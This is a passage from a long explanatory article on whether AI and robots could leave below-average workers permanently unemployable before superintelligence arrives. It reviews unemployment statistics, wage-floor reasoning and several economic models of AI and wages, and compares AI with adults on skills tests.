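# How AI automation could make many workers permanently unemployable before superintelligence

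## What it means for workers to become permanently unemployable

A person is permanently unemployable if, for the rest of their working life, they cannot find any job that pays at least the lowest wage they are willing and allowed to work for. Some people who build or study AI think that AI systems and robots could put a large share of the workforce in that position. The strongest version of this claim is that machines would only need to be as able as a below-average worker and cheap enough to run, so this could happen before any AI far exceeds the best human minds.

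The worry that machines will make workers unemployable is about as old as the computer. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that machines would devalue the human brain for simple and routine decisions (Radical Notes reprints the text as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive this, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that was worth buying.

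Suppose a data-entry clerk types figures from invoices into an accounting system, and her employer replaces her with software that reads the invoices. This is displacement, the loss of a job or task to a machine. If she is packing boxes in a warehouse three months later, the economy has reabsorbed her, perhaps at lower pay. If she is still applying for jobs, she is unemployed, and if she has stopped, she has left the labor force. She is permanently unemployable only if no employer would ever pay her enough, whatever she retrained for.

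Most public warnings about AI and jobs don't go as far as predicting that workers will become permanently unemployable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) carried a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Even if that forecast came true in full, nearly everyone affected could be back at work a few years later.

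### Why the unemployment rate can miss it

The US government counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and could start work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Workers waiting for recall from a layoff also count. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is everyone either working or unemployed. Someone who gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labor force.

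In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 work and 40 are looking for work, so the unemployment rate is 40/640, or about 6%. Software then displaces 100 clerks, and none of them finds other work. At first the rate jumps to 140/640, or about 22%. Once all 100 have stopped looking, it falls to 40/540, or about 7%, almost back to where it started, although the share of adults at work has dropped from 60% to 50%.

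One broader official measure adds people who want a job, are available and have looked within the past twelve months, but it misses a clerk who sent her last application thirteen months ago. The ratio of employment to population does reflect her joblessness, but it also changes when people retire or go to college. It can also understate joblessness, because anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, even someone who only earned twenty dollars walking a neighbor's dog.

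The unemployment rate can fall even as jobs are lost, as happened on a small scale in the United States in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the rate fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The share of adults working or looking for work slipped to 61.8%, according to *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (Xinhua, 2026). These figures don't establish that AI was the cause. The economist Dean Baker, whom Xinhua quotes, warns against taking one month in isolation and points out that with net immigration near zero, even slow job growth can keep unemployment from rising.

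The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys displaced workers every two years. The survey counts people aged 20 and over who lost a job because their plant closed or moved, their employer had too little work, or their position was eliminated. Automation is only one possible cause of these job losses, and no survey can show that people are permanently unemployable until much of their working life has passed.

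### The wage floor

Whether anyone will hire the clerk depends on her wage floor and her wage ceiling. The floor is the lowest pay at which she is willing or legally allowed to work. Minimum-wage law sets it in some places, benefits set it in others, and the price of food and rent sets it where neither exists. The ceiling is the most an employer will pay her, given the price of getting the same output from a machine. When the ceiling drops below the floor, she and an employer cannot agree on a wage. Wiener's example was an American laborer with a pick and shovel, who could not live on pay low enough to compete with a steam shovel.

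If the wage floor is a legal minimum, a legislature can lower it, and some people who were unemployable will then find work, though it will be badly paid. If the floor is the cost of living, people need money from another source, such as a wage subsidy or a relative, before they can afford to take a job that pays less. So whether a person is unemployable depends on a country's laws and prices as well as on its machines. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears an "unemployed or very-low-wage" underclass, which would include people who earn very low wages above the floor and so are poor but not unemployable.

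### The argument in six premises

AISafety.info's *Will superintelligence make a large part of humanity unemployable?*, a page for newcomers to AI risk, is probably the shortest statement of the argument. If AIs can perfectly replace all human labor, standard labor models predict that wages will fall until people are competitive with the cost of running an AI. If that cost is below what workers need to subsist, they end up without work. The one exception the page allows is that people who still own capital may prefer to hire humans, for signaling or other reasons, even where an AI is better and cheaper. Despite the title, superintelligence plays little part in the argument. According to AISafety.info, a superintelligence could quickly gain more material power than any group of humans, which would make employment irrelevant.

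That version starts from AI that can replace everybody. Starting from machines that match only the weaker part of the workforce asks less of the engineers and more of the economics, since many jobs would still exist and the clerk might get one of them. Spelled out, the weaker starting point needs six premises:

1. Machines can do what workers like the clerk can do.
2. They cost less than those workers' wage floor.
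3. Industry can build enough of them, counting both chips and robots.
4. No other paid task remains for these workers at or above the floor.
5. The condition lasts for the rest of their working lives.
6. It arrives before superintelligence.

Each kind of evidence is relevant to one or more of these premises. Tests that compare AI systems with workers are relevant to premise 1, as are estimates of exposure (the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up). The prices of AI models and robots are relevant to premise 2, and also to premise 3 where they depend on how many machines factories can make. Economic models can be used to work out what would happen to wages if the earlier premises held, which is relevant to premise 4. Employment records and the history of displaced workers can be used to test premises 4 and 5, but only for the machines that existed at the time. Forecasts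 and arguments about the order of events concern premise 6.

The conclusion requires all six steps to hold. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 26% chance. They are not independent, since a cheaper and more versatile machine makes several of them more likely at once, but the calculation shows why someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

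The claim that workers will become permanently unemployable goes further than the usual case for mass unemployment. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that the people most alarmed about AI and jobs rely on three premises: AI will soon be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it rapidly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up the loss. These premises don't require the loss to last a working life or to come before superintelligence. They do include adoption, which is not listed separately among the six. It falls partly under cost, because reorganizing a firm around a machine is expensive, and partly under timing, because a slow rollout makes it more likely that superintelligence arrives first.

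Superintelligence here means roughly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant by it, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AISafety.info uses the same definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a vaguer term, used here for a system that can do all or nearly all the work people are paid for. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but they can later agree that they are above it. In principle, the argument requires neither AGI nor superintelligence, because machines could match a clerk at everything she can do and still be unable to perform surgery.

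### As able as a below-average human at what?

A machine can be "as able as a below-average human" at a single task, at a whole job, or at everything a person could do for pay. Software that reads invoices as accurately as a clerk meets the first standard, and pocket calculators met it for arithmetic decades ago without making anyone unemployable. The clerk's whole job also includes phoning a supplier about a missing page and noticing that someone has billed the firm twice. A machine that does all of this displaces her, but she can still apply for a warehouse job. The third standard includes jobs she has never held but could learn in a few months.

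The argument depends on this last and widest meaning, because premise 4 fails if there is still any kind of work that the worker can do, that pays at least the floor, and that has openings for people like her. No single machine has to cover the whole range, since a language model at the desk, a robot in the stockroom and a driverless van could do it together. But machines also have to take up new kinds of work about as fast as she could, or the new jobs will go to her.

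Holden Karnofsky, in *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI*, doubts that this is a modest standard. Machines able to do everything that, say, 10% of humans can do might need human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skills. Karnofsky thinks AI that automates scientific research could well come sooner, which casts doubt on premise 6.

Uneven machine abilities are part of the trouble. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observed that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, many of them will be far past human level by the time it has the full set of human skills. By the time a machine matched the clerk at folding laundry or calming an angry customer, it would long since have overtaken her, and most other people, at bookkeeping. Grace's title also makes cost part of the definition. Even human cost is too lenient a standard for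 the present argument, because the machine has to cost less than the wage floor.

People's abilities are uneven too. A clerk who scores poorly on reasoning tests may be a very good care assistant. This counts against what Amodei calls "slicing by cognitive ability", in which AI overtakes the least able people first and then works its way up, leaving those it passes unable to find work. Amodei's evidence is that Anthropic's models went from mediocre to very strong at coding, and that the same progression is now starting in white-collar work generally. But this is all work done at a screen, where the abilities that tests measure probably matter most.

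### Half of which people?

Ord's essay contains the best-known use of permanent unemployability as a milestone for AI. It gives examples of changes dramatic enough to count as transformative AI: a misaligned AI would be powerful enough to seize control of the world, technology would be advancing twice as fast as before, or AI would have "made 50% of people permanently unemployable". The essay does not define "permanently unemployable", and readers have argued over the phrase since.

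One dispute is about which population Ord's milestone refers to. It cannot mean half of all people losing work, because the world's labor force is only about 45% of its population. If Ord means half of the labor force, farming complicates the claim. About a quarter of the world's workers were in primary agriculture in 2019, many of them smallholders whom AI might affect only indirectly. Tractors replaced much of the farm labor in rich countries, so one reader goes too far in concluding that these jobs are here to stay. Still, "unemployable" hardly applies to a family that eats what it grows, because it has no employer to lose. The milestone makes most sense for people of working age in economies where most of them live by wages.

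The other dispute is about who counts as unemployable. One reader suggested counting those who stay officially unemployed until they leave the labor force. A second reader replied that most people leave it by retiring, so an aging population could reach 50% without any AI. They added that where benefits are generous, some people who could work may choose not to. The second reader also asked about a laid-off office worker who moves back to their parents' village and finds a job in the local shop or school.

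Defining unemployability by the wage floor settles most of these cases. The worker in the village shop is employed if the shop pays the floor. A laid-off worker living on savings is unemployable only if no employer would pay them the floor. If they could get such a job but have enough savings to turn it down, they have retired early. Benefits are harder to handle because they help set the floor. The same machine at the same price could make more people unemployable in a generous welfare state than in a less generous one, even though people in the generous state might be much better off.

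Ord's own probability curve for transformative AI uses a loose definition that mentions only the power to take over the world and a doubled rate of scientific and technological progress. Because the definition doesn't include employment, a date from the curve is not a forecast of mass unemployability.

### The lump of labor

Automating half of today's jobs is different from leaving half of today's people with no work they could do that is worth paying for, a distinction that also came up in the argument over Ord's milestone. Economies have been through something like the automation of half their jobs before. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, as Amodei recounts, and the figure is now in the low single digits. Their descendants went into factories and then offices. By Tawil's figures, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

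Economists therefore tend to respond that predictions of mass unemployment commit the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does is lost to people. The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?* attributes this fallacy to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century.

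Arbital's *Will Narrow AI Seriously Affect Long-Term Employment?* uses hot dogs to illustrate the error of assuming that people will buy the same amount after automation reduces the labor needed. A hot dog takes 2 units of labor and a bun takes 1, so 30 units of labor make 10 of each. A machine then cuts the labor in a hot dog to 1 unit. Making 10 of each would now take only 20 units, leaving a third of the workers idle. But hot dogs are now cheaper to make, so people can afford more of them, and some of the sausage makers move to making buns. The economy settles at 15 hot dogs and 15 buns, which takes all 30 units of labor. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that real economies behaved this way for centuries.

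In the hot-dog example, the sausage makers keep their livelihood by moving to bun-making, which still needs human hands. AI might change this. If a machine can also make buns for less than a baker can live on, machines will do the extra work however much demand for hot dogs grows. So the argument for permanent unemployability does not have to assume a fixed amount of work, and someone who accepts everything in the hot-dog example can still hold premise 4. But they need a reason to think that the machine will also be good at the next job. Amodei argues that it will be, because AI increasingly matches the general cognitive profile of humans and so will be good at the new jobs that automation would ordinarily create. The record of re-employment comes from machines without that breadth, such as threshing machines, so it is strong evidence about narrow automation but much weaker evidence about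 a general substitute for labor.

The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, argues that some paid tasks would remain for people even if machines could do everything. These include tasks where people have a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less other output than machines would to do the same work. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that demand for human labor is infinite but argues that the work need not pay enough to live on.

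## What economic models say about the wages of replaceable workers

The price of machines limits what any remaining human work can pay. Suppose the data-entry clerk processes 20 invoices an hour, and her employer can buy software that processes them for 30 cents each. The software would do an hour of her work for $6, so no employer will pay her more than that per hour to type invoices. A clerk who types twice as fast could still earn up to $12 an hour, so a falling machine price hurts slow workers first.

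The value of the work also limits her pay. If an hour of street sweeping is worth $5 to the local shopkeepers, they won't pay her more than that, even if a sweeping robot would cost them $40. So the most she can earn at a task is the value of an hour of her output or the machine's price for the same output, whichever is lower. Her wage ceiling is the highest of these figures over all the tasks she can do:

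wage ceiling = max over tasks of min(value of an hour's output, machine price of the same output)

| Task | Value of an hour of her output | Machine price of the same output | Most she can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing invoices | $20 | $6 | $6 |
| Packing mixed boxes | $18 | $15 | $15 |
| Sweeping the street | $5 | $40 | $5 |

The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. If that is her wage floor, she loses her typing job to the $6 software, because hiring her to type at any legal wage would cost more. But she can still earn up to $15 packing boxes. She becomes unemployable only when employers would pay her less than $7.25 for packing and for everything else she could learn to do.

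If 100,000 former clerks start packing boxes, an additional packer is worth less to employers. But a packer is worth more if AI makes customers richer and they order more boxes. Economists build models to work out how such effects combine to determine wages across a whole economy, and the models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

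*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy that has AGI, defined as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with computing power. In the long run, a person competing with AI in this economy earns the value of the computing needed to replace them at whichever task they can do that requires the most computing.

Suppose it takes 1 unit of computing to reproduce an hour of the clerk's typing and 30 units to reproduce an hour of her packing, and each unit could earn 50 cents elsewhere. She will pack boxes and earn $15 an hour, because hiring her frees 30 units, worth $15, for other uses. The wage-ceiling rule still applies, and the scarcity of computing sets the machine price.

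Firms may leave some work, such as hospitality or crafts, entirely to people if the economy can grow without more of it. This work pays less than the computing needed to replace it would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it. So as computing power expands, wages stop keeping up with economic growth, and the share of national income that goes to workers shrinks toward zero.

Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model, which is why he concludes that AGI does not make human skills obsolete. But the model has no wage floor, and it is as consistent with a wage of $2 an hour as with one of $200. The actual level depends on how much it costs to run AI.

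Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already uses everyone in the most productive way.

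The proof assumes that computing and labor are the only scarce inputs. If land is also scarce, the people in the zone have to outbid the AGI economy for it. The result also applies only to total wages, so the clerk's wage could fall while the total rises.

In *Robot Arithmetic* (2019), Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning reached a similar conclusion about new technology in general. They assume that markets are competitive, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that labor is the only input in fixed supply. If machines and other investment goods then get cheaper relative to consumer goods, average wages rise in the long run, though not necessarily every worker's wages.

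In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose as it becomes fully automated. The three also doubt that doubling labor and computing would double output, since inputs such as rare earth minerals might stay scarce. And if the owners of AI gained enough political power, workers might no longer earn what their work is worth.

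How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least computing, and workers gradually move to the rest. If computing is plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms automate each task as soon as they learn how. A worker's wage then drops suddenly once AI can do every task she can. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, and think that computing costs could keep people cheaper than AI at many tasks for a long time.

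### How wages can collapse before machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which wages can collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. Production needs every kind of task, and extra output of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Machines can do every task up to a level of complexity that rises over time. At first, people work only on tasks that machines can't do, and they earn more than machines because workers are scarce relative to the work. Automation then spreads machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer.

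Suppose all machines together can do ten times as much work as all people together. When machines can do half of the tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of machine work and each remaining task gets 2 units of human work, so human work is scarce and well paid. When machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%, every task gets 11 units and human work is no longer scarce. Past that point, firms send some people back to automated tasks, where they compete directly with machines. Competition then brings every wage down to what a machine earns for the same work.

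In general, if machines can do K units of work and people can do L, the threshold is K/(K + L) of all tasks, or 50% when their capacities are equal. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which uses the tenfold ratio, wages rise until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

More investment in machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. In the simulations, wages grow forever if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but collapse after about three years if machines can do every task within five.

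In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse, but they start growing again around year nine, once investment has caught up. A clerk who became unemployable early in that scenario could be employable again within a decade, so even a collapse in wages would not establish premise 5, that workers stay unemployable for the rest of their working lives.

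Two extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, automation eventually outpaces investment and a worker's wage falls to what a machine earns for its owner, no matter how many tasks are hard to automate. If AI also automates research, productivity can grow fast enough to raise everyone's wages, even after wages have collapsed.

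The extension most relevant to below-average workers assumes that each person can handle tasks only up to a certain level of complexity. Once machines pass that level, the person earns only as much as a machine, while more skilled people can gain. This matches Amodei's idea that AI displaces workers in order of cognitive ability. Like his idea, the extension ignores how a person's abilities vary across different kinds of tasks, because it ranks workers and tasks on a single scale.

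In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell objects to how Korinek and Suh calculate the wage once machines are perfect substitutes for people. They hold one parameter fixed while changing another, and an equally reasonable choice could give an arbitrarily different wage. So even if wages fall as their model predicts, it gives no particular reason to think they would fall below $7.25.

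### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where output Y depends on technology A, labor L and capital K. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows. Barnett counts AGIs as additional labor because they can do any human job.

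Suppose a is 0.6 and the effective workforce grows tenfold:

- If capital stays the same, the wage falls by about 60%.
- If capital also grows tenfold and b is 0.4, the wage doesn't change.
- If capital grows tenfold but b is only 0.3, because land or energy is scarce, the wage falls by about 21%. Technology would have to improve by about 26% to make up for this.

In the short run, wages fall if companies can add AGIs faster than factories and roads, unless technology improves enough to compensate. In the long run, wages fall if some inputs can't grow and technology stops improving. Barnett argues that technology must stop improving eventually, since even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

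He guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are his judgment, not results of the equation, and they allow for regulation and for customers who prefer human workers, both of which could keep wages up. Even if wages did crash, he expects that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity.

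Subsistence is lower than the wage floor in most rich countries, so workers there could become unemployable well before wages fell to the level he forecasts. But his argument also requires machines that can do every job, whereas the claim about unemployability requires only machines that match a below-average worker.

#### The comparative-advantage objection

A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can process 1,000 invoices or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a clerk can process 20 invoices or cook 10 meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could process 10 invoices, but the clerk could process only 2. The clerk should therefore cook while the machine processes invoices.

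If each invoice earns the machine's owner 1 cent, a machine-cooked meal costs the owner 10 cents in lost income. The clerk can't charge more than that, so she earns at most $1 an hour from her ten meals. She gains from specializing, since she would earn only 20 cents typing, but she can't live on $1 an hour. Barnett makes essentially the same point, that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but is consistent with any wage, however low.

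Her pay depends on how scarce machine time is. If it were so scarce that processing an invoice earned 30 cents, a machine-cooked meal would cost $3 and she could earn $30 an hour. Restrepo adds that people and machines need not specialize completely. With enough computing, machines do both jobs and set the price of each, just as a very large country can set prices when it trades with a small one.

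#### Replies to Barnett

Treating AI as capital doesn't determine whether it will raise wages. Some critics reply that AI is a kind of machine, so it should be modeled as capital, which has raised wages throughout the industrial era. But Trammell does model AI and robots as capital, and still finds that full automation could raise or lower wages.

If doubling all inputs doubles output, a country with twice as many workers and twice as much equipment pays about the same wages as before, and adding robots is much like adding workers. In Trammell's models with a single kind of labor and a single kind of capital, wages reliably fall only if robots are close to perfect substitutes for people and scarcity of something else, such as land, limits output. He thinks this scarcity has only a weak effect today, because natural resources account for a small share of total spending on inputs.

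Trammell argues that people might still be hired at a decent wage even if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because a kilowatt-hour could then produce so much that it might become very valuable.

Wages can also fall even when land is plentiful. If factories without people become profitable enough, investors stop paying for the tools that people work with. In one of Trammell's examples, this drives wages toward zero. He wrote in a comment to Barnett that this might make him more pessimistic about wages than Barnett is.

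Full automation can also raise wages for people whose skills complement robots without raising them for everyone else, if neither group can move into the other's work. A below-average worker who can't retrain is likely to be in the second group, so she would have little protection even if the average worker did well.

### Workers who know less than the AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) presents the model closest to the claim. In the model, people who know more can solve a larger share of work problems alone. Less knowledgeable people try problems first and ask more knowledgeable people for help when they get stuck. Giving help takes time, so experts are scarce. Firms can then rent AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge and can either do the work or give help.

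A person who knows exactly as much as the AI always earns less than before AI. There are so many AI agents that some work alone, and competition lowers the rent of an agent to the value of what it produces alone. A person with the same knowledge can't earn more than that rent, whereas before AI they earned more by working with others. Any people who gain are among those who know the most and sometimes those who know the least.

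Ide and Talamàs illustrate two cases in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and helping someone takes half as long as trying a problem. Solving their equations for these cases gives the following changes in pay:

| | AI knows more than 42.5% of people | AI knows more than 85% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Person who knows the least | falls by about 25% | rises by about 19% |
| Person who knows as much as the AI | falls by about 26% | falls by about 15% |
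| Person who knows the most | rises | rises |

The weaker AI hurts the least knowledgeable people because it competes with them for routine work and draws the best experts away from helping them. The stronger AI gives them cheap help with problems they could never solve alone, and roughly the least knowledgeable three-fifths of people gain, although the AI knows more than any of them. This is evidence against the idea that AI displaces everyone below its own level, but the results for the weaker AI support the worry about machines that match a below-average worker.

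If technical limits or regulation restrict AI to giving advice, the least knowledgeable workers do even better, because AI no longer competes with them for routine work. However, total output is lower.

None of these people lose their jobs, because the main model assumes there are always more production opportunities than people and AI agents can pursue. It also has no wage floor, so everyone is worth employing at some wage. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs instead assume computing is so abundant that opportunities run out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed.

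That extension comes closest to the claim of any result here. It requires AI capacity to outgrow the supply of useful things to do, a stronger condition than AI being cheaper than people. Anyone relying on it would have to explain why firms would run out of opportunities when lower costs usually lead people to buy more, as in the hot-dog example.

In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), people and AI are good at different things. The AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person. Improving the AI where it is weak lowers wages by taking away some problems that the person would have solved, but raises wages by taking away others on which the person would have wasted time and failed. Either effect can be larger, unless people and AI can combine their knowledge perfectly, in which case wages fall. Everyone in the model has the same abilities, so it can't show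 what happens to below-average workers.

### Moving from desk work to physical work

In most of these models, machines can do physical work as well as desk work. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) instead assumes that AI takes over only the tasks that people can do remotely. A clerk who loses a typing job can then move to physical work, which here includes any job that must be done in person, such as classroom teaching or surgery.

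In the main scenario, physical work and desk work complement each other. Better recipes are of little use without cooks, so extra intelligence adds less and less. Automation at first raises wages by making the economy more productive, but later lowers them as more people move into physical work. Box packers' wages then fall even though the wage ceiling set by the price of machine packing stays high, because each additional packer adds less value.

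The result depends on how fast AI grows. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise the whole time desk work is being automated and then level off. If physical and desk work can easily replace each other, for example because people accept an online class instead of a teacher in the room, wages fall more steeply as automation nears completion.

Workers in the model move freely between the two kinds of work, so it leaves out clerks who are too frail to pack boxes or who live too far from a warehouse. It also assumes that machines remain poor substitutes for people in physical work. If capable robots become cheap, clerks can no longer fall back on that work.

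### How long displaced workers stay out of work

In the models described so far, people who want a job at the going wage find one immediately. Two other models include the time it takes to find a job, so workers in them can be unemployed even without a wage floor.

In Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, AI improves by learning from the workers who use it and gets worse as errors accumulate. Better AI makes workers more productive, but it also gives firms more chances to replace them. The economy can settle into one of three steady states:

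- **No AI:** AI never takes off, and employment stays at its normal level.
- **Some AI:** firms replace workers until too few are left for AI to keep improving. When Wang and Wong fit the model to US data, productivity roughly triples and employment falls by 23%, with about half of the loss in the first five years.
- **Unbounded AI:** AI keeps improving, and a worker who uses it is worth more to a firm than AI alone. Firms keep their workers, and employment rises slightly in the long run.

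For some plausible parameter values, the same economy could end up in either of the last two states, depending on what firms expect. The 23% figure depends on AI needing to learn from workers. If AI could improve without them, displacing workers would not limit further displacement.

Even a 23% loss of employment would not make anyone in this model permanently unemployable, because all workers are alike and each unemployed person has the same chance of finding a job, however long they have been looking. The unemployed are a large group, but its members keep changing, so the model does not show the same people staying out of work, as permanent unemployability would require.

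*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a small labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. Firms dismiss 21.5 people in an average run, and 94% of them find work again at some point, but only 17.6 have a job when the run ends.

Unemployment rises more, by 9.2 points, when AI costs as much as people than when AI is cheaper. Cheaper AI leads firms to expand and create more jobs, some of which go to people. At equal cost, firms expand less and dismiss no one, but AI applicants still get many of the openings because they apply constantly and never hold out for better pay.

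The result depends mostly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In Fofanah's tests, unemployment rises by between 0.3 percentage points, when customers respond strongly, and 7.2 points, when they respond weakly. If firms can't add positions at all, which is the lump-of-labor assumption, unemployment rises by 23.7 points. Dropping that assumption removes about five-sixths of the effect in the main scenario.

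Fofanah uses stylized parameters and offers the results as an illustration of a mechanism rather than a forecast. Wages are fixed, so displaced people can't win jobs back by accepting less, and the simulation can't show whether the wage ceiling would fall below the floor.

### Jobs that people want other people to do

AISafety.info allowed one exception to its argument, which was that people with money might prefer to hire humans. Such a preference raises the price of an acceptable machine substitute. Thompson and colleagues point out that this price is effectively infinite for athletes, because sport's value comes from human struggle and achievement.

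Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages can keep growing. But the preference for people may not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it could become hard to justify letting human judges decide cases. Customers might also eventually be unable to tell a robot from a person.

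Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is absolute, even in care work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, a preference for people just means that replacing them takes more computing.

The preference for humans would also have to cover jobs that displaced workers could get. Athletes and judges are rarely below average at their work, and there are few such jobs. The clerk would need customers who will pay extra for a human waiter, receptionist or carer. If many displaced workers apply for those jobs, the pay falls even without competition from machines, because the wage ceiling also depends on what one more waiter is worth.

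## Tests that compare AI systems with workers of different ability

AI systems can read documents and do office arithmetic better than most adults, and they often match professionals at short office tasks, though they still fail at most longer projects. But most tests on real work compare AI with skilled professionals, so a system can fail such a test and still be more useful than a below-average worker.

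### Reading and arithmetic

The broadest comparison with ordinary adults uses the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives this test to people aged 16 to 65, using everyday material such as notices, price lists and charts. Scores run from 0 to 500 and fall into six bands, from below Level 1 to Level 5. In literacy, people at Level 1 can find a single piece of information in a short text. At Level 2 they can combine two pieces or draw a simple inference, and at Level 3 they can work through a long text and ignore what is irrelevant. People at Levels 4 and 5 can weigh evidence from complicated texts. People correctly answer only about two-thirds of the questions at their own level, so the bands are not strict limits.

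In a 2017 report for the OECD, Stuart Elliott placed computers on this scale. He asked experts which of the survey's questions computers could answer with existing techniques, then compared the result with the scores of adults at each level. About two-thirds of workers in OECD countries were using their literacy, numeracy and digital problem-solving skills at a level comparable to that of computers, according to Education and Employers' *Can computers perform workplace tasks better than people?*. Only 13% used these skills every day at a level clearly above computers, according to the OECD.

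In 2021, the OECD collected new ratings from experts, who judged that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). They expected AI to be able to solve both tests completely by 2026, as Media & Learning's *OECD report warns of education falling behind technology in new publication* notes. These ratings were experts' opinions, not AI systems' test scores. But the experts gave them before ChatGPT was released, and the survey's questions are probably now too easy to measure the best models.

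So AI meets the narrowest standard for being "as able as a below-average human", which is matching that person at a particular task. The survey doesn't measure whether a clerk can calm an angry supplier, lift a box or remember what her manager asked for last week.

### People with low scores have jobs

Elliott's two-thirds all had jobs, even though computers could match them at reading and arithmetic. In the latest round of the survey, from 2022–23, 26% of adults across OECD countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, and only 12% reached Level 4 or 5. Most adults in the lowest group have jobs, although they are less likely to work than people with high scores. Many of them clean, cook, drive or look after people, and their employers care little whether a phone can read better than they can.

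Low scores therefore don't make people unemployable today, but that could change if machines become both good and cheap at the other things these workers do.

#### Zero marginal product

Some people think a group of workers is already unemployable. After the recession of 2008–09, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that some of the workers American firms had laid off were "zero marginal product" workers, meaning that the firms could produce just as much without them. A firm would lose money by paying such a worker any wage, so cutting the minimum wage wouldn't get her hired. Cowen pointed out that output had recovered much faster than employment, as one would expect if the people who lost their jobs had added very little to output.

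A recovery without much hiring could have other explanations. Employees afraid of losing their jobs may have worked harder, or firms may have found better methods when money was short. And a worker who adds something can still be jobless if her work is worth less than the minimum wage.

The recovery that followed is evidence against the idea that most of the laid-off workers were worth nothing to employers. US unemployment fell from 10% in October 2009 to about 3.5% at the end of 2019. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job also rose, from about 75% to about 80%, so unemployment didn't fall only because people stopped looking for work. These totals don't follow individuals, so some people may never have worked again, but they can't have been most of those who lost jobs in the recession.

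#### The military's minimum score

US law bars the military from enlisting people who score in the lowest tenth on its aptitude test, which covers vocabulary, reading and mathematics. People who score in the next two tenths can make up no more than a fifth of each year's recruits. Some commentators conclude that about a tenth of the population can't do any useful work.

That doesn't follow, because the military is an unusual employer. It trains recruits at great expense, may send them into combat, and pays everyone of the same rank and length of service the same basic salary. It therefore has good reasons to reject people a laundry would gladly hire. But the rule does show that an employer that can't offer weaker applicants lower pay may reject them instead.

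### Short tasks from real jobs

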